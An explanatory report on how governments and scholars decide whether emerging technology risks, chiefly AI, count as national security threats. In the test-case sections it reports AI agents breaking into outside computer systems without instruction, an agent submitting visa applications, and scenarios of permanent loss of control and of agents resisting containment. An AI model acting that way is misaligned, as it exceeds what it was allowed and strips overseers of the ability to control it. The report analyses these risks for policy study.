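# How national security frameworks decide which emerging technology risks count as security threats

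## What a national security framework is and what it does with a risk

A national security framework is the set of strategies, assessments, registers and laws that a government uses to decide which dangers to treat as national security matters and which to leave to ordinary policy, such as public health or labour law. The oldest parts of these frameworks deal with war, espionage and terrorism. Many governments have since added pandemics, floods, cyberattacks and power failures. More recently they have had to decide where artificial intelligence (AI) fits, often before anyone could tell how large the danger was.

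When officials learn of a new technological danger, somebody has to decide which office handles it and with what powers. In December 2026, news emerged that several AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and files unreadable to outsiders. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes two warnings issued on the same day. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's classified and military networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. The NSA also signed a joint statement saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. The other signatories were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which looks after the country's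 computer infrastructure more broadly.

The same finding led to an urgent advisory for some computers and a fairly calm notice for the others, mostly because of whose computers they were. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA believes that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can, and a military secret stolen today may still matter in ten years. So the agency told operators of secret networks to isolate and monitor whatever they could not repair at once. For the rest of the internet, a group of large technology companies said they were helping organizations make the change.

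### The four kinds of instrument

Governments sort dangers with four kinds of instrument, and each yields a different product.

In a national strategy, ministers or a president set the state's priorities for the coming years, and departments plan around them. The British government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy does this for a single field, and Defence Online (2026) reports that departments expect to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028. A strategy compels very little by itself, but an official who can cite a line in it has a stronger case for funding.

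An intelligence threat assessment produces warnings for political leaders. Analysts in the intelligence agencies judge who might do harm, by what means and how soon. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies and advises the president, oversees this work.

In a risk register, officials estimate how likely each danger is and how much damage it would do, and make a department responsible for it. The best-known example is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. In its reply to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, the government described lead departments for each catastrophic risk and a single ministerial committee, set up in July 2024, that oversees the work. A separate register, the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 slower-moving dangers. The technology department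 also keeps a register for AI alone, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a minister's answer to Parliament printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A legal power lets officials impose orders, bans and controls once they have made whatever finding the law requires. However, officials can also make findings that do not allow them to compel anyone. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump authorized the NSA to determine which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, developers can then choose whether to submit those systems for government review before release.

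Different people run these instruments, so a danger can appear in one and be missing from another. It can also be assigned to a body whose work spans all four. In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders: the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the consumer-protection and competition agency, a senior Pentagon technologist and the head of the federal personnel office. This mix of security and civilian officials is odd whether or not AI is purely a security matter.

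Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, adds that the group is to consider how the government could use its existing authority to respond better to AI incidents. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, says the companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept those promises.

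The Justice Department has its own AI task force. Its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, concerns misuse of AI by foreign states, transnational criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. All of these dangers come from people or organizations, whereas the intelligence director's group has a heading for the control of the AI systems themselves.

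### Threat, hazard and risk

A threat, in the narrow sense, is an actor with the intent and capability to do harm, while a hazard is a source of possible harm that needs no hostile intent. For a commuter who leaves her bicycle outside a railway station every day, a thief who has bolt cutters and wants the bicycle is a threat, and a worn brake cable is a hazard.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose that thieves take such a bicycle one year in five and that a new one costs £500. Her average loss from theft is then £100 a year. Suppose also that the cable snaps in traffic one year in two hundred, causing an injury that costs £20,000. Her average loss from that is also £100 a year. Although the two risks are equal in size, she relies on a lock and the police for the first and a mechanic for the second, because a thief, unlike a cable, can be deterred or arrested.

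Governments make the same distinction, though not always neatly. The UK Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* separates "malicious threats" by people who seek to do harm from accidents and natural hazards, but it covers both kinds. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights dangers including a pandemic, hostile states, a terrorist incident, power cuts and major flooding.

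The meaning of "threat" varies. The Cabinet Office also writes of threats to lives, health and the economy in general, without implying an enemy. The NSA similarly described the encryption discoveries as a "significant threat", though the discoveries were mathematical and any hostile intent would have come from people who might later use them.

### What follows when a danger becomes a security matter

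When a government treats a risk as a security threat, intelligence collection, funding, secrecy, emergency powers and some deference from the courts tend to follow. None of these is automatic, and a risk may lead to one without the others.

Intelligence agencies can direct informants, intercepts and analysts toward the people and places involved in a risk. They need staff and a mandate to do this, and public documents contain some evidence of both. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, and a 2026 intelligence bill in the U.S. Congress has a section on the agencies' activities in biology.

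Funding for a risk usually comes through a strategy, since an entry in a register carries no money. Defence Online reports that commitments under the British biological strategy include a new pandemic plan, backed by around £1 billion in health protection measures, and a network of national biosecurity centres, backed by £1.83 billion. Few risks left to ordinary policy can count on sums like these, though pandemics would probably have attracted money after Covid-19 however they were classified.

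Governments have good reason to keep weaknesses secret, since attackers could exploit them, but secrecy also makes the official judgement hard to check. A US official would not say which companies had found the encryption weaknesses, and Wall Street Journal reporters could not establish how serious the findings were, according to the Journal text in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The public version of the British register also leaves out classified material, as IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023) notes. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes secret safety measures that the White House was preparing with AI companies while lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

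Emergency powers let ministers act faster than ordinary legislation allows. Britain's general emergency statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets them make temporary regulations in an emergency. Officials can also influence companies by threatening to use a power, since a company that believes the threat may change its behaviour before anyone signs an order. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon technologist on the Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use tools including export controls, which restrict what a company may send abroad, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government.

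Finally, judges tend to defer more to the executive when it invokes national security than when it defends an ordinary regulation such as a food-labelling rule. They often cannot see all the evidence, and many doubt that a court is the right place to weigh it. How much they defer depends on the country and the statute, and can determine whether it is worthwhile for an affected company to bring a challenge.

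### Three groups of AI risk

AI researchers classify the same dangers using their own scheme, which they did not take from government ministries. The most widely backed version appears in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report recommends no particular policy. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into three groups according to how the harm comes about.

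Malicious use covers intended harms: fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover harms from systems behaving in ways their developers or users did not want, from unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, and the report includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy in this category. The report warns that European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A European official and a reader of the report could therefore agree that a risk is systemic but mean different things.

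### Four test cases

Four cases, at least one from each group, make it possible to follow an AI danger through a security framework step by step.

In the pathogen case, a small group that intends harm uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen. The model supplies knowledge the group lacks.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. In the unauthorized agent case, an agent breaks into outside computers though nobody told it to. Its developer can still stop it once somebody notices.

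In the loss-of-control case, a developer permanently loses control of a very capable AI system, and nobody else, including the state, can regain control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradual displacement case, in which people lose influence over decades as AI takes over economic and political functions. No attack or breakdown starts the process, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

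The evidence behind the four is very uneven, and for the pathogen case it is indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They write that it is difficult to assess how far material obstacles still hold such people back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later warning, from an international meeting of experts in April 2026, that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

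The unauthorized agent case has already happened in some form. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the government's new demand for incident reports to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents that involved government systems. According to Stan, the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

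Experts disagree about loss of control. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. They judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough. But they relied on evidence published before December 2025, and the government-system incidents came to light well after that.

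The case for gradual displacement rests more on argument than on observation. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and they need human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US national output for over a century, so a government that wants revenue, or a company that wants customers, has had to keep people reasonably productive and content. If AI does the work instead, that need weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grow rich from AI can spend money shaping laws and opinion in favour of more AI. Competition pushes in the same direction, since firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that do not.

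Bengio and colleagues call this kind of process "passive" loss of control. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, but they discuss parts of the passive kind under human autonomy. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such gradual scenarios, objects that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as a test, because a framework that can handle only dangers already under way is not much use for emerging technology.

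## How scholars have defined a security threat

Officials need some idea of what security is to sort dangers, but they seldom write it down. For a long time, scholars did little more to define it. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, complained that Cold War specialists had treated an issue as a security issue if military force was relevant to it, and as "low politics" if it was not. By that rule, an AI system that escapes its developer's control is a security problem only if military force could help deal with it.

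A few writers proposed definitions. Each can be used to test the four cases by checking which of its clauses a case meets and which it fails.

### Damage to what a country already has

By 1952 Americans were defending all sorts of policies by appealing to national security. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Wolfers (1952) pointed out that even supporters of the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping project with mainly economic aims, stressed its value in wartime, while some opponents said that an enemy could easily attack it. He thought the phrase "national security" was still meaningful, provided that people specified what they meant by it.

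Wolfers defined security in an objective sense as "the absence of threats to acquired values" and in a subjective sense as the absence of fear that somebody will attack those values. Acquired values are what a nation already has and wants to keep, above all its independence and territory, but for some nations also rank, possessions and special privileges. A nation's fear can differ from the actual threat. After the First World War, the French demanded extra guarantees because they thought themselves in exceptional danger, and other powers suspected them of hysteria. Wolfers added that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, although hindsight sometimes shows who misjudged it. People who argue today about loss of control over AI face much the same difficulty in judging how likely it is.

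All four test cases involve acquired values, including gradual displacement, in which people lose influence they already have. The word "attack" is harder to apply. Wolfers took from the journalist Walter Lippmann the idea that a nation's security rises and falls with its ability to deter or defeat an attack. The pathogen case has an attacker, and the gradual displacement case has none. The other two are harder to classify, and nobody had reason to consider the problem they raise in 1952. An agent that breaks into a company's computers acts as a hostile hacker would, and the company may be unable to tell the difference for days, but no person ordered the break-in.

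Baldwin reworded the definition of security so that it no longer required an attacker. He defined it as "a low probability of damage to acquired values" and used earthquakes as his example. A state can deter an invasion but cannot make an earthquake less likely, though it can still reduce the damage by adopting building codes. Under this definition, both deterrence and building codes provide security, and all four AI cases can count as security threats.

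Baldwin warned that if security covers every threat to everything a state values, the word becomes almost a synonym for national welfare and no longer helps anyone choose between policies. He therefore asked people who use the word to say whose security they mean, which values they want to protect, how much security they want and against what threats. To compare policies, he wanted them to state the means, the cost and the time period as well.

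Two officials can both say that loss of control over AI threatens national security and mean different things. The first may be thinking of her own country's position over the next five years, and of a foreign laboratory that takes too many risks. The second may be thinking of everyone's survival for as long as anyone can foresee, and of laboratories at home as well as abroad. The first may want her country's companies to hurry, while the second may want all companies to slow down. They would quickly discover this disagreement by answering Baldwin's questions, but could otherwise overlook it for years.

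Baldwin also argued that security must be weighed against other goals. He held that the value of a little more security, like that of a little more gold, depends on how much one already has. Some writers call security the prime value because people cannot enjoy anything else without it, but Baldwin replied that one could say the same of breathable air. His reasoning applies even to human extinction. A government can only lower the risk somewhat, not eliminate it, and must still decide what to give up in return.

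### Ullman's two conditions

Richard Ullman's 1983 definition in *International Security* did much to widen the subject. Florini and Simmons (1998) quote it in full in *New Security Thinking*, a review of the North American literature. Ullman counted an action or sequence of events as a threat to national security if it threatened either to degrade the quality of life of a state's inhabitants "drastically and over a relatively brief span of time" or to significantly narrow the range of policy choices open to the government or to people, groups and companies within the state. He wanted officials to give matters such as scarce resources and migration the kind of attention and money they gave military threats.

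The quality-of-life condition requires harm to be both drastic and fast. An engineered pandemic easily meets it. A break-in at one software company is fast but not drastic, so it usually doesn't qualify, though a break-in that shut down a power grid might. Loss of control over a system meets the condition if the system does its damage within weeks, but may not if people lose control gradually over twenty years. Gradual displacement doesn't meet it, however bad the eventual outcome, because the harm is too slow.

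Ullman's condition about choices sets no time limit. In the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the government cannot easily risk angering the AI companies whose taxes it depends on, and citizens whose work nobody needs cannot get their way by going on strike. Gradual displacement therefore counts as a threat under Ullman's definition, which requires only one of the two conditions.

But many other things also narrow a government's choices, including a large public debt, an ageing population and most treaties. Only the word "significantly" excludes them from the definition, which doesn't say how much narrowing is significant.

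Ullman later revised his view. In 1995, as Florini and Simmons report, he wrote that calling something a national security problem "accomplishes nothing except obfuscation" if a state's organs of violence are unlikely to be part of the solution. He now saw environmental decay as a threat to well-being rather than to national security. This later test depends on whether force could help solve a problem, not on the harm the problem causes. Police, and perhaps soldiers, can help stop people who are making a pathogen, but it is hard to see what they could do about gradual displacement. In the loss-of-control case, they might cut the power to a data centre early on, but force would be no use once control was permanently lost.

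### The United Nations panel

In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a group of former ministers and other senior figures to reconsider what the UN should protect its members from. In his note to the General Assembly, he described deep divisions among member states over the nature of the threats they faced and when to use force.

The United Nations report *A more secure world* (2004) defined a threat to international security very broadly, as any event or process that leads to large-scale death or a lessening of life chances and undermines states as the basic unit of the international system. Because the definition includes processes, a threat need not involve an enemy or happen suddenly, so the report listed poverty, infectious disease and environmental degradation alongside war and terrorism.

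However, the panel's definition requires a danger both to harm people on a large scale and to undermine states. Gradual displacement would easily qualify if either were enough, since it may well harm people on that scale. It is much less clear that it would undermine states, because a state that no longer needs its citizens could be richer than before and harder to overthrow. Such a state would remain a "basic unit" even if most of its people had lost their say.

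The table gives the result for each test, including results too plain to need an argument.

| Test | Pathogen | Unauthorized agent | Loss of control | Gradual displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfers (attack on acquired values) | Passes | Unclear: no person intends the attack | Unclear: no person intends the attack | Fails: nobody attacks |
| Baldwin (probable damage to acquired values) | Passes | Passes, though the damage is usually small | Passes unless the probability is very low | Passes |
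| Ullman 1983 (quality of life) | Passes | Usually fails: not drastic | Passes if fast | Fails: too slow |
| Ullman 1983 (range of choices) | Passes if an outbreak forces severe restrictions | Usually fails: few choices lost | Passes | Passes |
| Ullman 1995 (a role for armed force) | Passes | Usually fails: engineers can stop it | Passes for prevention only | Fails |
| United Nations panel (mass harm and weaker states) | Passes if the outbreak is large enough | Fails | Passes | Probably fails: states may stay strong |

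### Deudney's objection

Many scholars thought the wider definitions were a mistake. Daniel Deudney, then at Princeton, argued in 1990 against linking environmental damage with national security, and published a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the following year. He criticized writers including Ullman and Jessica Tuchman Mathews, an environmental policy expert who had worked on the National Security Council.

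National security, he wrote, had always centred on organized violence, and environmental damage has little in common with that. Both can kill, but so can old age and accidents, which nobody calls security threats. Pollution is not especially national, since it crosses borders and the people who cause it often live in the same country as the people who suffer from it. Hardly anyone intends it, whereas states plan their wars. Armies are also the wrong institutions for repairing the environment, he argued, because they are secretive and hierarchical and train their professionals to kill and destroy, while the repair requires nearly everybody to change how they farm, build and deal with waste.

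Deudney also distrusted security rhetoric. Environmentalists hoped to borrow the urgency that people feel in wartime, but he expected it to fade. He also thought that crash programmes were often bad, citing the American plan for synthetic fuels after the energy crisis of the 1970s. Finally, he feared that nationalist feeling would lead people to blame foreigners, so that Americans would worry more about forests in Brazil than about their own.

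The wideners had several replies. Mathews had argued in 1989 that felling forests leads to poor soil and bad harvests, which can bring down governments, according to a summary in *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Deudney doubted that war would follow. He argued that people who grow poorer may spend less on their armies, and that countries that can buy what they need have little reason to take it by force. Matthew's *In Defense of Environment and Security Research* (2002) made a more modest claim: environmental stress contributes to insecurity in places such as Haiti and Pakistan, though the insecurity is rooted in long practices of exclusion and exploitation.

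Hough notes that pollution kills over 10 million people a year, around 100 times as many as war, terrorism and other political killings combined. But Deudney had already granted that many things kill people without threatening security. He wanted to know which of them belong with the military and intelligence services, and a death toll does not settle that.

CNAS concluded that Mathews had won the debate with Deudney because Congress and the executive had increasingly required the Pentagon to plan for environmental change. Those requirements show that linking environmental change to security had become useful in Washington, but not that the link was sound. CNAS made a stronger, narrower argument about raw materials. Deudney believed that industry could find substitutes for almost any of them, but a shortage of the metal indium could hamper American intelligence systems, which would be a security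 problem even by his strict standard.

The National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997) records that other critics agreed with Deudney, arguing that if security means everything, it means nothing. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports the political scientist Marc Levy's warning that if the public came to see every international environmental problem as a matter of national security, it would probably push policymakers to pursue the wrong enemies.

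How much of this applies to AI depends on the case. Deudney's objection hardly applies to the pathogen case, where people intend to kill, and police and intelligence agencies know how to look for them. It applies almost entirely to gradual displacement, which nobody intends and whose remedies would probably lie in tax, employment and election law.

The two cases in between are harder. Unlike carbon dioxide, a capable AI agent might change its behaviour when somebody tries to contain it. The point about institutions is also weaker here, because only a few companies train the most capable systems and security agencies already protect computers from intruders. But those agencies habitually keep secrets, and outside researchers cannot learn much from a failure that nobody will describe to them.

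Deudney's warning about nationalism may be the part of his argument that applies best to AI. He wrote that in environmental matters the enemy is "we" and not "they". Similarly, a developer that loses control of its AI system endangers its own country as much as any other, but a government that thinks in terms of national security will still find it easier to worry about foreign developers.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

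All these writers assumed that one can look at a danger and decide whether it is a security threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked instead how people come to treat a danger as a security threat. They called this process securitization. The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a familiar example. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the parts of the process.

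A speaker with some authority, in this case President George W. Bush, claims that something threatens the existence of an object to be protected, here the American nation. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. Congress and most of the public accepted it, so the government could take exceptional measures, those outside normal politics, such as detention without trial. If the audience had rejected the claim, Bush's attempt would have failed and remained only a "securitizing move".

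A speaker can persuade people that something is a security threat even if the danger is not real or is smaller than the speaker said. Wæver himself warned that states may use this process to expand their power without good reason.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The speakers were AI scientists and company executives, and the object to protect was humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as a call for action beyond ordinary risk management. That seems a little strong, because although the statement does claim an existential threat, it says only that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" and names no measure, exceptional or otherwise.

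Gradual displacement would be very hard to securitize because a speaker would have no enemy to name and no particular day on which to declare an emergency. Exceptional measures would also give more power to the state, one of the institutions that people in this scenario are losing control over.

### When securitization is justified, and why it fails for humanity

In a 2011 article, the political theorist Rita Floyd proposed three criteria for when securitization is morally right. There must be an objective existential threat, one that exists whatever people believe. The object the speaker wants to protect must be morally legitimate. The response must be appropriate to the threat, which for Floyd includes the speaker being sincere about its purpose.

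Someone who seeks emergency powers to prevent loss of control over AI would easily meet Floyd's second criterion, a legitimate object of protection, if that object is humanity. A country's lead over its rivals is a more doubtful object, and a company's lead does not qualify. Floyd also requires an objective threat, which is much harder to establish while experts disagree, and if the sceptics are wrong there may be no later chance to correct them. This requirement is sensible as ethics, but an official who has to decide beforehand can only estimate whether it is met. It is easier to apply to pathogens because epidemics have happened, though many attacks with a pathogen would fall well short of threatening a state's existence.

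Attempts to securitize dangers to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization, have a poor record. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2023 University of Toronto doctoral thesis in which Nathan Alexander Sears argues that past attempts failed mainly because each great power thought first of its own security, and rivalry pushed it to put national power ahead of everyone's survival. Sears argues that the great powers have room to agree when they think first of humanity.

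Buzan and Wæver suggested in 2009 why the nation's security so often comes first. Mid-sized groups, such as states and civilizations, hold people's loyalty better than humanity as a whole does, perhaps because each has a clear outsider to define itself against. An AI system that nobody controls might one day be such an outsider for humanity, but rival governments are much more familiar in that role.

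States that act in their own interest can still benefit everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest, and only later negotiated the treaty that bans such weapons. The United States ended its own programme partly to keep its adversaries from acquiring the same weapons. Something similar could happen in the pathogen case. A government that makes its AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tightens the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, also protects foreigners, even if it only means to protect its own citizens.

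The risk of losing control of AI could rise or fall. If a government orders companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from terrorists. But if it focuses mainly on winning the AI race, it may spend more and take less care, and its rivals may do the same. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention an extreme case, in which one state attacks another's data centres to stop it from gaining an unbeatable lead. They conclude that the choice of whom to protect matters less than how a government describes the threat and what it does about it. This usefully corrects Sears, but the two views are compatible, because a government that describes AI mainly as a Chinese threat has usually already chosen whom to protect.

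### Twenty-five American texts on AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also examined how Americans talk about AI and security. Their employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, funded the study, which appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning official documents, public statements and articles by people or bodies with some influence. The texts came from US government institutions, from technical and scientific groups and independent experts, and from the press (CNN and *The New York Times*).

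The two researchers marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They based the first list on securitization theory and added to it after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared, noted which codes appeared together, and read the passages where the important ones overlapped.

Scholars of climate policy have distinguished threat-based language from risk-based language. In threat-based language, a speaker points to direct harm, often from a named adversary, and calls for urgent and exceptional action. In risk-based language, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people treat the issue as one good to trade off against others. In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, Rickli and Vllasi (2025) describe a general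 shift in international security from threat-centred to risk-based thinking, and argue that state-centred frameworks cope badly once non-state actors can get hold of technologies such as AI.

The researchers coded passages in the 25 texts as "risk" 1,135 times and as "threat" 383 times. Government bodies differed considerably. The researchers compared President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of the coded passages in the order and 3.3% in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.6% and 10.7%. The commission referred to China 696 times.

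Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development, contained no security language of either kind. Most of the scientific groups spoke of humanity rather than the nation. The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, combined talk of existential risk with fairly conventional requests for research and regulation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, was an exception. In a 2024 essay, he wrote of protecting the "free world" against rivals such as China.

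Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, with defence and security bodies talking about threats and executive departments tending to talk about managing risk. They also considered whether the president influences the language, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this inconclusive, and a 2020 order by Trump reads more like the risk-based texts.

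The explanation based on mandates is plausible, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A report with 696 references to China affects the totals far more than a one-sentence statement. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the coded passages in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. That share probably reflects the subject the service had to cover as much as any view of the danger. The researchers also submitted the article in November 2024, so they could not include anything officials said after AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

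## What national strategies include and leave out

Governments seldom publish a definition of security as exact as Baldwin's or Ullman's, so readers have to infer one from the dangers that governments choose to list in their strategies. These lists differ between countries, and the US list changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025.

### Two American strategies

Every US administration since Ronald Reagan's has produced a National Security Strategy (Lawfare, 2025). President Joe Biden's *National Security Strategy* (White House, 2022), published in October 2022, gives equal weight to competition with other major powers, above all China and Russia, and to "shared challenges" that cross borders: climate change, food insecurity, communicable diseases, terrorism, energy shortages and inflation.

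Biden's officials evidently expected people to take the shared challenges less seriously than they took China. They wrote that such challenges are "at the very core of national and international security". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told reporters that they were "not secondary to geopolitics", according to *Biden Emphasizes Climate Change, Pandemics Alongside China in New US Security Strategy* (2022).

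Of the six shared challenges, only terrorism always involves someone who intends harm. Biden's list therefore resembles the United Nations panel's and is the kind of list Deudney argued against.

The Biden administration's October 2022 National Security Strategy included inflation in its list of shared challenges that cross borders, but not AI. The administration discussed technology under "Shaping the Rules of the Road", alongside cyberspace and trade. Elsewhere it wrote that competition over "foundational technologies" was intensifying, and it accused Russia and China of using technology for coercion and repression. It therefore treated advanced technology largely as a matter of competition with rivals. Timing probably explains part of this, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until seven weeks later.

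The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November and released on 4 December, opens by criticizing its predecessors. It calls the strategies written since the Cold War "laundry lists" that stretched the national interest until almost nothing fell outside it, and argues that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing." Baldwin had made much the same objection to broad definitions. The strategy also argues that the country cannot give equal attention to every problem in the world, and that earlier leaders misjudged how many burdens Americans were willing to carry for causes with no visible connection to their interests.

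The 2025 US National Security Strategy lists five "core, vital national interests". Four concern regions: a Western Hemisphere stable enough to discourage mass migration to the United States; an open Indo-Pacific and an end to foreign damage to the American economy; a free and self-confident Europe; and a Middle East that no adversary dominates. The fifth is for American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", to lead the world.

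The 2025 text mentions climate change only as an "ideology" that the administration rejects. It does not mention pandemics, though Biden's officials had placed communicable disease at the core of security three years earlier. Voters had since elected a president with a different idea of what security was for, and nothing scientists learned about pandemics in those years would explain the omission.

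However, the 2025 strategy is narrow only in some respects. Trump's officials want to protect Americans from "cultural subversion" and predatory trade practices. They write that long-term security is impossible without spiritual and cultural health, which requires more "strong, traditional families". By Baldwin's standard, this is about as broad as a concept of security can get. The strategy is narrow mainly in the causes it considers, since most of the dangers it describes come from a person, a government or an organization, usually a foreign one.

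A paragraph on infrastructure is an exception. The administration wants infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters as well as foreign threats, and that can prevent or limit "any events that might harm the American people". An AI agent shutting down a power grid would be such an event, whether or not anyone had sent it. An official seeking money to prepare for an unauthorized agent could cite that sentence, but she would have to make the connection to AI herself. The strategy describes AI as a technology in which the United States should keep its lead, a field that will decide future military power, a reason to produce cheap energy and an export that has won over the Gulf states, but never as a danger.

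The gradual displacement case comes close to qualifying as a security threat. The Trump administration's national security strategy calls for "a gainfully employed citizenry" and lists job destruction among the harms the country must protect its people from. But job destruction appears in a chapter on Asia, between unfair trading practices and industrial espionage. The strategy treats lost jobs there as a security matter because foreigners take them, and it does not address jobs that American companies automate.

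### AI in the 2026 threat assessment

A president's strategy also influences what the intelligence agencies look at. When Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the Annual Threat Assessment to senators in March 2026, she said it followed the priorities in Trump's strategy (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). This makes the agencies' work more useful to the president. But analysts are supposed to warn leaders about dangers the leaders have not thought of, and that is harder when the leaders choose the topics.

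The U.S. Intelligence Community's assessment (2026) makes a milder version of the argument for narrowing. The agencies urge caution about assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. They focus on the following year and give AI its own section under "Technological Challenges", next to quantum computing.

Most of that section is about competition. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and report that it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. They explain why advanced chips matter and what makes them difficult to produce. They also say that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that it could help people design weapons, conduct cyber operations and build more autonomous drones.

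The agencies describe AI as a danger in itself in two short passages. In the first, they call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the second, they write that military and intelligence uses carry risks from AI autonomy, which engineers must reduce before the systems are widely deployed. Gabbard used stronger language with the senators, speaking of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

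That sounds a lot like the loss-of-control case, or at least the unauthorized agent case. But the agencies are less specific about it than about North Korea, where they describe what the regime wants, what weapons it has tested and what it is likely to do next, with words such as "probably" to show their confidence. They don't estimate how likely humans are to lose control of AI, cite any incident or explain how it might happen. The sentence is advice, so a president who reads it cannot tell whether the danger ranks above or below a new Russian satellite. However, the agencies used information available up to 14 March 2026, months before the break-ins by AI agents came to light.

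Parts of the pathogen case appear in different places in the assessment. The pages on weapons of mass destruction deal mainly with states, especially China, North Korea and Russia. The agencies also warn there that advances in biotechnology could lead to novel biological threats or the accidental release of a pathogen, so they accept that an accident can belong in a threat assessment, at least in biology. But they attribute the danger to fields such as synthetic biology and genome editing, and do not mention AI models that give a small group the knowledge it lacks. The AI section does not contain anything like gradual displacement either. The agencies present AI's growing effect on every industry as a reason to stay ahead.

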